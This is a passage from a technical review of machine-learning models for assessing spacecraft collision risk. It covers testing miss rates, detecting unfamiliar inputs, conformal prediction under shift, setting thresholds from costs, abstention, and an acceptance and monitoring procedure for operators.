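NASA's classifier detected every high-risk event in its test, but Mashiku and colleagues do not state how many there were. Even if it had been tested on all 27 high-risk events in the set of 782 and had detected every one, it could still miss one in ten high-risk events in future use.

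To show that its miss rate is below 0.1%, a model must be tested on about 3,000 high-risk events without a miss, or about 4,700 with one miss. ESA's public archive, which covers about four years of operations, contains 30 events with a final Pc of at least 1 in 10,000. The larger NASA archive studied by Elkantassi and colleagues had 318 above that level, and a model that detected all of them could still have a miss rate of 0.9%. No single operator is likely to collect 3,000 such events within the life of a model.

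The calculation also assumes that the test events are independent and resemble future ones. If 3 of 27 events were slow encounters and the model detected all three, its miss rate for slow encounters could still be as high as 63%. If the test contained no slow encounters, that miss rate could be anything from 0 to 100%. An analyst should therefore report the number of high-risk events of each kind next to every detection rate.

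### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Nobody can test a model on every kind of event, so software should also check whether each new event resembles the training data, a step called *out-of-distribution detection*. A simple version compares each input with its range in the training data. That is enough to flag a relative speed of 3 m per second if the training data contained only fast crossings.

Some events are unusual only in the combination of their inputs. The Mahalanobis distance, used earlier to test covariances, can detect these as well:

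$$d^2(x)=(x-\bar x)^{T}S^{-1}(x-\bar x)$$

Here $\bar x$ is the average of the training inputs and $S$ is their covariance. Suppose that the time since the debris was last observed and the uncertainty in its position have a correlation of 0.9, because uncertainty grows between observations. If both are two standard deviations above average, $d^2$ is about 4, which is ordinary. If the time is two standard deviations above average and the uncertainty is two below, $d^2$ is 80. Neither value is unusual alone, but the combination suggests that the reported position uncertainty is too small.

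With many inputs, the distance can miss a single strange value. For 44 independent Gaussian inputs, the number Tok and colleagues used, $d^2$ averages 44 and exceeds about 69 in 1% of ordinary events. An event with one input five standard deviations from its average, but otherwise ordinary, would exceed 69 less than half the time. Analysts should use range checks as well as the combined distance. Disagreement within an ensemble is another useful but fallible sign of an unusual event.

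The alarm level can be set using held-out ordinary events. If 1% of them exceed it, about 1% of future ordinary events will cause a false alarm. Estimating how many unusual events the alarm will catch requires a separate test with unusual events.

Published tests of this kind on CDMs are hard to find. The closest orbital result comes from *GPU-Accelerated Astrodynamics World Models for Spacecraft Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026), in which a network predicts what a spacecraft's sensors should observe as it approaches another craft. The researchers tested it on 25 normal approaches and 20 in which a Dragon capsule, absent from the training data, was docked at the destination. A score based on the mismatch between prediction and observation classified 98% of the 45 approaches correctly. If the researchers chose the score's cut-off using the same 45 approaches, that figure overstates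 its accuracy on new ones. The task was also easier than it would be for most conjunctions, because the capsule grew larger in view as the spacecraft approached.

A conjunction data message (CDM) sent the day before a geomagnetic storm may look ordinary, and checking its contents will not reveal that the storm is coming. The software therefore needs outside information, such as alerts about solar eruptions and updated manoeuvre plans. It should also keep its warning that an event is unfamiliar separate from its risk forecast, because many unfamiliar events are harmless, and many dangerous events resemble those in the training data.

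### Stress tests with simulated events

An analyst can simulate the missing cases, for example with the Kessler package. *Spacecraft Collision Risk Assessment with Probabilistic Programming* (Acciarini, Metz and colleagues, 2020) describes an early version of its simulator, which follows two objects for seven days and issues CDMs if they come within 5 km of each other.

A good stress test changes one condition at a time. Starting from encounters that end in a direct hit, an analyst could produce versions in which:

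- the density of the atmosphere rises sixfold two days before TCA
- one satellite changes its speed by 1 cm per second without notice
- sensors observe the debris only once
- the real position errors are twice as large as the reported ones
- the first message arrives six hours before TCA

For each version, the analyst records how often the model misses the danger, how often the true value lies inside the stated range, and how often the check for unfamiliar inputs flags a case. A model that misses many collisions in a simulated storm but flags nearly all of those cases as unfamiliar is safer than one that misses fewer but flags none.

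The researchers tested whether the simulator could work backwards from messages to orbits. They gave it the first of 16 CDMs from a simulated event and drew 70,000 samples to find orbits that would explain the message. Several quite different explanations fitted. An analyst could do the same for a real warning, then simulate how each possible pair of orbits would change during a storm.

Three thousand simulated collisions are easy to generate, but detecting all of them limits a model's miss rate only for simulated events. The orbit method that Acciarini and colleagues used is too crude to simulate a storm realistically, and they matched the simulated covariances to ESA's only by eye. The classifiers that Sánchez and colleagues trained on simulated encounters did well in simulation but failed on the most urgent real events. A failure in a stress test is therefore more informative than a success,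 because it reveals a weakness to investigate, while a success may only mean that the simulation was too easy.

### Conformal prediction under shift

Conformal prediction sets the width of its ranges from errors on past events, so its guarantee fails when those errors are no longer typical. Suppose a model forecasts the final $\log_{10}P_c$, and 5% of the calibration events occurred in disturbed space weather. The chosen range misses 8% of the quiet events and 40% of the disturbed ones, which is 9.6% overall and meets a 90% coverage target. If solar activity then increases until half of all events are disturbed, the range will miss 24%, with no visible change in the ranges themselves.

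This is an example of *covariate shift*, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not. Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to correct for it in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Each calibration event receives a weight equal to the ratio between how common its inputs are now and how common they were in the calibration data:

$$w(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

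In the example, the weight is 0.5/0.05 = 10 for a disturbed event and 0.5/0.95 ≈ 0.53 for a quiet one. The usual conformal rule then uses weighted shares of the errors instead of counts, and assigns the new event's weight to an infinitely large error. The ranges widen enough to bring average coverage back to at least 90%.

The correction makes the result less reliable, because it depends mainly on a few heavily weighted events. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) recommends a common rule of thumb for the effective number of events:

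$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With 1,000 calibration events, of which 50 were disturbed, $\hat n$ is about 190. With only four disturbed events, each would have a weight of 125. A new disturbed event would then make up more than 10% of the total weight, so a 90% set for it would have to include every possible outcome, which is right because four events are too few to justify a narrower set.

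Like the unweighted guarantee, the weighted one holds only on average over possible calibration sets. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) examines how to guarantee coverage for the particular set in use, with a stated confidence, by requesting a higher coverage level than needed. Simple bounds for this depend on the largest weight and can be very pessimistic. In one of the paper's examples, a small group has a weight of 21 and all other cases have weights near 1, but such a bound treats the whole calibration set as 21 times smaller.

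In practice, an analyst has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to distinguish calibration events from current ones. If the classifier gives an event a probability $r$ of being current, the event's weight is proportional to $r/(1-r)$. If the classifier can separate the two groups perfectly, they don't overlap and no weighting will help. Researchers are still studying how errors in the estimated weights affect coverage, and *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) notes that a 2024 study had left the exact large-sample distribution open.

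Angelopoulos and colleagues show that a similar weighting can correct for *label shift*, where the share of each outcome changes but events with a given outcome look the same as before. ESA's competition had roughly this kind of shift, with far more high-risk events in the test set than in the training set.

A severe storm violates the assumptions behind both corrections. A CDM that would normally precede a falling risk may precede a rising one, so the relation between inputs and outcomes changes. Adding solar activity to the inputs helps only if the calibration data include similar activity, and NASA's archive from 2015 to 2018 contains no storm like the one in May 2024.

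### Evidence from spacecraft images

Chenni and colleagues measured how badly coverage can fail when test data differ from the data used for training and calibration. They trained and calibrated a network to locate a spacecraft in computer-generated images, then tested it on 9,531 laboratory photographs of a model spacecraft, taken in diffuse light or under a direct lamp.

They also tried a *domain-aware* calibration, in which a second network altered the computer-generated calibration images to look like the photographs. The changes did not move the spacecraft within each image, so the known positions remained correct and no photograph needed a label.

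| Calibration images | Requested coverage | Diffuse light | Direct lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-generated | 95% | 96.6% | 96.8% |
| Computer-generated | 90% | 80.4% | 66.0% |
| Computer-generated | 70% | 10.4% | 1.5% |
| Altered to look real | 95% | 94.5% | 93.7% |
| Altered to look real | 90% | 93.6% | 92.9% |
| Altered to look real | 70% | 92.1% | 87.9% |

With the original calibration, many failures were silent, meaning that the network returned a plausible set of positions that did not include the true one. At a requested coverage of 90%, silent failures occurred for 8.0% of the photographs in diffuse light and 18.1% of those under the lamp. At lower requested coverage, the rate reached 43.5%. With the altered images, the rate never exceeded 3.3%, but the sets were much larger. In two example photographs, the typical radius of the region around each point on the spacecraft grew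 from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111.

The domain-aware method has no formal guarantee. Chenni and colleagues cite a bound on the damage,

$$\text{coverage}\ge1-\alpha-d_{TV}(P,Q)$$

where $d_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of values. $P$ and $Q$ are the distributions of the error scores on the calibration images and the real ones. The altered images therefore don't have to look perfect, as long as the network makes similar errors on them. But measuring the distance requires labelled real images, which are missing in orbit. The test was also favourable, because the network that altered the images had learned from the same photographs later used for testing.

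The percentages don't apply to conjunctions, but the method would probably fail in the same way there. An analyst who calibrates a model on simulated CDMs should expect it to lose coverage on real ones, possibly without visible signs. The table also shows why a test should check more than one coverage level, since the original calibration looked sound at 95%.

The remedy is harder to apply to conjunctions. Changing the lighting in an image leaves the spacecraft where it was, but changing the atmospheric density in a conjunction moves both objects and may change the outcome, so an analyst would have to simulate the event again and compute a new label. There would also be fewer automatic signs of failure. In the image task, the 11 points on the spacecraft sometimes had no position in common, and the resulting empty set exposed the problem. A range for a single number, such as Pc, is never empty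 in this way.

Operators get their labels quickly, unlike in the image task. Every conjunction has a last CDM within about a week of the first, so an operator can measure recent coverage and recalibrate. This works for gradual changes, such as the rise in solar activity over several years. But the worst of the May 2024 storm lasted about two days, and many decisions would have been due before enough outcomes had arrived to show that the ranges were too narrow.

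## Using the model's output in the decision

An operator who receives a forecast several days before TCA can dismiss the event, watch it, request more tracking, prepare a manoeuvre or carry one out. The operator can reverse most of these choices when the next message arrives. A forecast with an uncertainty estimate is most useful for the early choices. At the commitment point there is little left to forecast, and the operator can apply the threshold to the latest Pc.

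| Action | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Dismiss | The final Pc is very unlikely to cross the threshold, and the event resembles those the model was tested on |
| Watch | A crossing is possible, and another message should arrive before the commitment point |
| Request tracking | The forecast range is wide, and better data could change the decision |
| Prepare a manoeuvre | A crossing is likely enough to justify the planning |
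| Execute it | Pc exceeds the threshold at the commitment point |

### One forecast with two uncertainties

Suppose that two models forecast the final $\log_{10}P_c$ of the same event. Both forecasts are normal with a mean of −5, so both have a median Pc of 1 in 100,000. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and the second of 0.5. The mean of Pc itself is

$$\mathrm{E}[P_c]=10^{\mu}\exp\left(\frac{(\sigma\ln10)^2}{2}\right)$$

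This comparison of the operator's options assumes that a manoeuvre costs 1 unit, a collision costs 10,000 units, Pc is the correct collision probability, and a manoeuvre removes all of the collision risk.

| | Standard deviation 1 | Standard deviation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the final Pc exceeds 1 in 10,000 | 16% | 2.3% |
| Mean Pc | 1.4 in 10,000 | 0.19 in 10,000 |
| Expected cost of manoeuvring now | 1 | 1 |
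| Expected cost of ignoring the event | 1.42 | 0.19 |
| Expected cost of waiting, then applying the threshold | 0.30 | 0.18 |

With the wider forecast, waiting has by far the lowest expected loss, at 0.30 units: 0.16 for the manoeuvre that may be needed later and 0.14 for the risk that remains when the final Pc is below the threshold. Waiting would remain the best option unless the loss from a late manoeuvre were more than about five times that from an early one. With the narrower forecast, waiting reduces the expected loss by less than 0.02 units compared with ignoring the event, which hardly justifies an analyst's time.

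Overconfidence is therefore more harmful than underconfidence. If the true standard deviation is 1 but the model reports 0.5, the operator will probably ignore the event, with an expected loss of 1.42 instead of 0.30. If the model reports too large a standard deviation, the operator does little more than give the event some unnecessary attention.

The mean depends heavily on rare outcomes. In the wider forecast, half of it comes from outcomes above about 1 in 500, which have a total probability of only 1%. ESA's public archive has far too few events above 1 in 10,000 to check such a tail, so the chance of crossing the threshold is a safer guide. The mean is still useful as a consistency check, because it should equal the latest Pc if the covariances are right. If the latest CDM gives 1 in 100,000, the wider forecast has a mean 14 times as high. An analyst should then find out whether the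 model has learned that such covariances are wrong or is itself wrong.

### Setting thresholds from costs

An action that costs $C$ and avoids a loss $L$ with probability $p$ is worthwhile if $pL>C$, so the threshold is

$$p>\frac{C}{L}=\frac{C_{\text{false alarm}}}{C_{\text{false alarm}}+C_{\text{miss}}}$$

If a manoeuvre costs $C$ and a collision costs $L$, a false alarm wastes $C$, while a miss costs $L-C$ more than manoeuvring would have. The usual threshold for manoeuvring, a collision probability $p$ of 1 in 10,000, corresponds to a collision that costs 10,000 times as much as a manoeuvre. An operator who also counts the harm that debris would do to other satellites should manoeuvre at a lower probability.

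When a team is deciding whether to prepare a manoeuvre, $p$ is the probability that the final Pc will cross the manoeuvre threshold. If being caught unprepared is ten times as bad for the team as preparing, it should prepare whenever $p$ exceeds 10%. Only the wider forecast meets this condition. A display that labels this probability simply as "risk" could lead the team to make the serious mistake of reading a 16% chance of crossing the threshold as a 16% chance of a collision.

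### Abstention and fallback

Sometimes the model should abstain and leave the decision to an analyst. Suppose that missing a high-risk event carries a loss of 100 units, an unnecessary warning a loss of 1, and review by an analyst who always decides correctly a loss of 0.3. If $p$ is the probability that an event is high-risk, dismissing it has an expected loss of $100p$ and issuing a warning has an expected loss of $1-p$. Review has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is between 0.3% and 70%.

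This rule works only if $p$ is reliable. For a slow encounter unlike anything in the training data, a model may return 0.01%, and software following the rule would dismiss the event. The software therefore also needs to abstain when inputs are unfamiliar or missing, whatever the value of $p$.

Abstention can make a model look better than it is. Suppose it abstains on 10 of 30 high-risk events and detects 19 of the other 20. Its detection rate is 95% on the events it classified but only 63% on all high-risk events, and analysts have to find the other 11. Abstentions will also cluster. A large solar storm could make most events unfamiliar on the day analysts are busiest, so an operator needs a way to rank the reviews without the model.

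When the model abstains, the operator can return to the physics-based calculation. Hall, Baars and Casali (2023) describe a NASA algorithm that starts with a fast estimate of Pc, checks whether the assumptions of the two-dimensional method hold, and moves to more accurate methods only as needed. A learned forecast could be added to this sequence as an optional step, so that the procedure is complete without it. The physics-based calculation still depends on the reported covariances, so an analyst should also look at the probability of detection.

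### Adding warnings and removing them

The evidence needed to justify using a model depends on whether it can only add warnings or can also cancel existing ones. Suppose an operator's current rule flags 27 of 30 high-risk events, and a model recognises half of such events. If the model can only add warnings, the operator still sees all 27 and may see one or two more. If it can cancel the rule's warnings, the operator may see only about half of the 27.

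Additional warnings take up analysts' time, can lead to unnecessary manoeuvres, and may make people less attentive to the next alarm. An operator notices these problems within weeks by counting the extra warnings, but doesn't notice a wrongly removed warning, because nearly all high-risk events end without a collision anyway.

*Safe-event pruning in spacecraft conjunction management* (Henry, Armellin and Gateau, 2023) proposes a method of the riskier kind, which aims to identify events that will not reach a high Pc and therefore need no further investigation. Such a filter could greatly reduce the number of investigations because almost all events are safe. But to show that it misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 high-risk events, an operator would need to test it on about 3,000 of them without a miss.

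A ranking can also remove warnings. If a team reads only the first 50 events on a list each day, the model's ranking in effect filters out the rest.

### Which events need more tracking

Using a model to decide when to request observations is less risky than using it to cancel warnings, because a mistake wastes sensor time but leaves the warning in place. Olson and colleagues at the space-tracking company Slingshot Aerospace designed their classifier for this decision. Five days before the time of closest approach (TCA), it forecasts whether the position uncertainty will still exceed 1 km one day before TCA.

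They used about 590,000 events involving the OneWeb constellation. They trained the model on June to November 2023, left out December, and tested it on January to June 2024. Besides the early covariance and the number of observations, the model received the object's size, type and orbit. Each day it listed the objects most likely to remain poorly tracked. The table gives the share of such objects that each method found, with the average number of wasted requests per day in brackets:

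| Requests per day | Largest early covariance | Covariance and number of observations | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.1% (6.4) | 10.1% (5.0) | 11.3% (3.2) |
| 40 | 18.5% (12.4) | 19.8% (10.5) | 21.7% (7.7) |
| 80 | 37.2% (24.4) | 38.3% (22.8) | 41.2% (18.5) |
| 160 | 61.0% (57.7) | 70.2% (55.1) | 72.7% (51.5) |

The figures imply about 149 poorly tracked objects per day, so even a perfect list of 20 could find only 13% of them. With 20 requests, the full model wasted half as many as sorting by covariance did, which is a useful gain. With 160 requests, its advantage in wasted requests was much smaller. The 61.0% for the simple rule doesn't fit the rest of the table, because 160 requests with 57.7 wasted leave 102 correct ones, or about 69% of 149. The rule's list may sometimes have been shorter than 160.

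Some events stopped producing messages before the last day, for instance because the operator changed its plans. Olson and colleagues counted these as well tracked. Without these events, the full model's wasted requests fell to 0.4 a day for a list of 20, but the simple rule wasted only 0.6, so most of the full model's advantage on the shortest list disappeared.

The study shows that a model can predict where uncertainty will remain large, but not that extra observations would have changed any decision. An object can be poorly tracked and still be certain to miss by a wide margin, so the best list of objects to observe again would combine this prediction with the chance that a better risk estimate would cross the decision threshold. Olson and colleagues leave the effect of extra observations, and the link with diluted collision probabilities, to future work.

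### Manoeuvring early

Forecasts can also help decide when to stop waiting. *A Markov Decision Process Framework for Early Maneuver Decisions* (Ferrara, Schillinger Arana and colleagues, 2025) divides the week before TCA into 21 steps, roughly eight hours apart. At each step, the software either manoeuvres the satellite or delays. A *Markov decision process* models a sequence of decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action.

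The state here consists of the miss distance, the debris's along-track standard deviation and whether the satellite has already moved. Ferrara and colleagues fitted random changes in the first two to messages from ESA's public archive. They then trained a small neural network by trial and error to minimize

$$\eta\,C_{\text{fuel}}+(1-\eta)\,C_{\text{risk}}$$

where $\eta$ sets the importance of propellant. The risk cost is 1 if the final Pc exceeds the threshold and −1 otherwise.

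The paper's equations show how much propellant an early manoeuvre saves. For small changes, they reduce to a total change of speed of

$$\Delta v\approx\frac{2s}{3t}$$

for a shift of $s$ along the track, where $t$ is the time between leaving the original orbit and returning to it. Doubling the time halves the propellant. (The paper's introduction calls the saving exponential, but it is only proportional.)

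Ferrara and colleagues compared the trained policy with a rule that decides 24 hours before TCA. Dividing total propellant by propellant per manoeuvre gives the approximate number of manoeuvres:

| Events | Policy | Total propellant | Per manoeuvre | Implied manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Trained | 0.7 kg | 2.2 g | 320 |
| Synthetic | 24-hour rule | 1.1 kg | 4.7 g | 230 |
| Historical | Trained | 0.7 kg | 3.1 g | 230 |
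| Historical | 24-hour rule | 0.6 kg | 4.7 g | 130 |

On historical events, the trained policy used a third less propellant per manoeuvre but more in total, because it moved the satellite much more often. The policy does not account for interruptions to the satellite's work. For a 300 kg satellite, saving under 2 g per manoeuvre is unlikely to make up for nearly twice as many interruptions.

The safety results are also mixed. Ferrara and colleagues claim in their abstract that the trained policy protects against collisions at least as well as the 24-hour rule. But when they varied $\eta$, the policy moved the satellite less often than the rule did in high-risk cases and more often in low-risk ones. This may be partly because the risk cost is the same for a final Pc just above the threshold as for one a thousand times higher.

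The simulation also lets the miss distance and its uncertainty change independently, although the value of waiting depends on how new tracking changes both together. The framework formulates the decision sensibly, but an operator should not adopt this policy without a better model of how events develop.

### What operators do in 2026

The largest collision-avoidance operation uses a much lower threshold than most. SpaceX (2026) reported to the US Federal Communications Commission that Starlink satellites made 207,152 manoeuvres between December 2025 and May 2026. First-generation satellites made 65,137 of them, or about 36 per satellite per year, and second-generation satellites made 142,015, or about 46 per satellite per year. Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, puts the total for the previous six months at 148,696, so the number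 rose by 39%.

SpaceX's satellites move when Pc exceeds 3 in 10 million, and the company also uses criteria based on miss distance. The constellation's size helps explain the low threshold. An operator with one satellite can ignore a Pc of 1 in 100,000 several times a year with little risk, but an operator who ignored 100,000 such conjunctions would expect one collision. The low threshold also makes dilution less of a problem. With a hard-body radius of 10 m and standard deviations whose product is 500,000 m², no direct hit would have a Pc above the usual threshold, but 99.7% would have a Pc above SpaceX's.

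A learned forecast is less useful at this threshold. The two forecasts at the start of this section give a 94% and a 99.9% chance of crossing 3 in 10 million, so the operator would plan a manoeuvre in either case.

SpaceX made more than 1,100 manoeuvres a day, too many for analysts to deliberate over each one. Such decisions can be automated without machine learning, using software that compares a calculated Pc with a fixed limit. Its errors come mainly from its inputs and from the assumptions behind Pc. A learned model has those sources of error and adds its own. The Starlink figures show that an operator can manoeuvre at this scale with a Pc rule, but they do not show that learned models are ready for the same work. Mashiku and Newman (2025) report that NASA's trials of learned models for risk assessment were discouraging.

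Bad inputs are a problem for either kind of software. SpaceX complains that some operators publish physically impossible paths or covariances that are far too small, and that others share no planned paths. When another operator's satellites pass through its orbits, SpaceX often agrees with that operator that the other satellite will act early and that SpaceX can still act close to TCA if the risk remains. A model trained on messages from before the other satellite's manoeuvre would have to account for such agreements.

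ESA's *CREAM* (2025) describes a ground-based prototype that issues alerts, plans avoidance manoeuvres and supports coordination between operators. Demonstrations in orbit are in preparation. The Spanish company GMV (2026), which leads the integration, said in February that it would deliver a version for "shadow operations", in which operators try the automatic functions in their own control centres before adopting them. Gugeanu (2026) presented the pilot work at an ESA event in July in *Pilot use and expansion of decision support and coordination systems*.

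ESA's original plan included learned models. GMV earlier described a prototype that would use machine learning to make autonomous decisions and would be validated on historical conjunctions. The announcements from 2025 and February 2026 describe automated decisions but do not mention machine learning, so they do not show whether the current version uses a learned model.

In the United States, TraCSS was still in a pilot phase in June 2026, with 52 pilot users and two national governments, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *"Pilot User" Map*. Together they had more than 11,125 satellites. Mediasat reports 70 major users and more than 11,345 satellites for August. The service includes a dashboard of each user's satellites and high-risk conjunctions, according to the office's *TraCSS Frequently Asked Questions*. Operators remain responsible for deciding whether to move their satellites.

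Mediasat also summarises an article in *The Space Review* which warns that a Pc threshold can turn into automatic permission to change orbit. The article proposes separating the assessment, the decision and the authority to execute it. Operators could approve small, reversible corrections in advance, while large changes would need stricter conditions. Under this separation, a learned model can contribute to the assessment without any authority over the spacecraft.

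### An acceptance procedure

Before a trial, the operator should write down what the model predicts, how long before TCA it predicts it, and whether it may add, reorder or remove warnings. The document should also name the simple method the model must beat and the results that would count as failure. If the mission must meet a standard for qualifying software or machine learning, the trial should follow that standard too.

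The first test can use the dataset and answer key that the Office of Space Commerce has published for checking conjunction-assessment algorithms. This test can reveal errors in the software that finds close approaches and prepares the model's inputs, but it cannot measure how well the model forecasts later messages.

The model should then run alongside current operations on every incoming message, with its settings frozen. Analysts should make their decisions without seeing its output, because a manoeuvre prompted by the model would change the outcome the trial is meant to measure. When an operator does manoeuvre, the software should keep calculating Pc for the original path where the tracking data allow it.

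A trial of this kind takes a long time to measure the model's miss rate. Hejduk and Snow counted about 1.1 events per satellite per year with a collision probability above 1 in 10,000 at altitudes of 600 to 800 km. A fleet of ten would have about 11 a year. If the model detected all 11, its true miss rate could still be 24%, and ruling out a rate above 1% would take 27 years. For a small operator, the live trial mainly tests false alarms, workload and software faults. It could justify letting the model add warnings, but letting it remove them would require shared archives from many operators.

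Results should be reported separately for each kind of event the model may be used on, grouped by factors such as orbit, relative speed, tracking history, lead time and solar activity. The operator should choose these groups in advance, to avoid picking only those where the model performs well. If a group has too few high-risk events to support a conclusion, the model should abstain for that group.

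For each forecast, the software should record:

- the exact messages and outside data that the model received
- the versions of the model, its training data and its calibration
- the forecast, its uncertainty and any sign that the event was unfamiliar
- what the analyst saw and decided, and when
- the later messages and any manoeuvre

Someone other than the developer should regularly rerun past cases from these records, because nobody can properly investigate a mistake if the software cannot reproduce its own forecast.

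The operator should keep monitoring the model after accepting it. Suppose the model gives 90% ranges and the operator checks them in batches of 100 events. If the model is calibrated, about 10 outcomes per batch should fall outside their ranges. If the events are also independent, 20 or more would do so in only about 1 batch in 500, so 20 is a reasonable alarm level. But if the true miss rate doubled to 20%, a single batch would trigger the alarm only about half the time. The operator should also watch for changes in the inputs, which can appear before any outcomes are known.

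Some changes come from the supplier of the messages. Wolff, Ramos and colleagues compare TraCSS with the US military's system in *Conjunction Assessment Performance and Operational Comparisons*. An operator who switches between the two should run both sets of messages through the model for a while, because differences in covariances or in the calculation of Pc could worsen the predictions of a model trained on only one set. A new version of the model also needs its own trial.

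The operator should set the conditions for withdrawal before anyone depends on the model. It should stop using the forecasts, at least until an investigation is complete, if:

- the model dismisses an event that the existing rule correctly flags as high-risk
- coverage in any important group passes its alarm level
- a severe solar storm begins and the model has not been tested on a comparable one
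- the message supplier changes its method without a parallel trial
- abstentions exceed the number that analysts can review

Withdrawing the model is practical only if the older procedure still works. Analysts should therefore continue to handle some events without it, and the software should be able to switch the model off without interrupting the Pc calculation.
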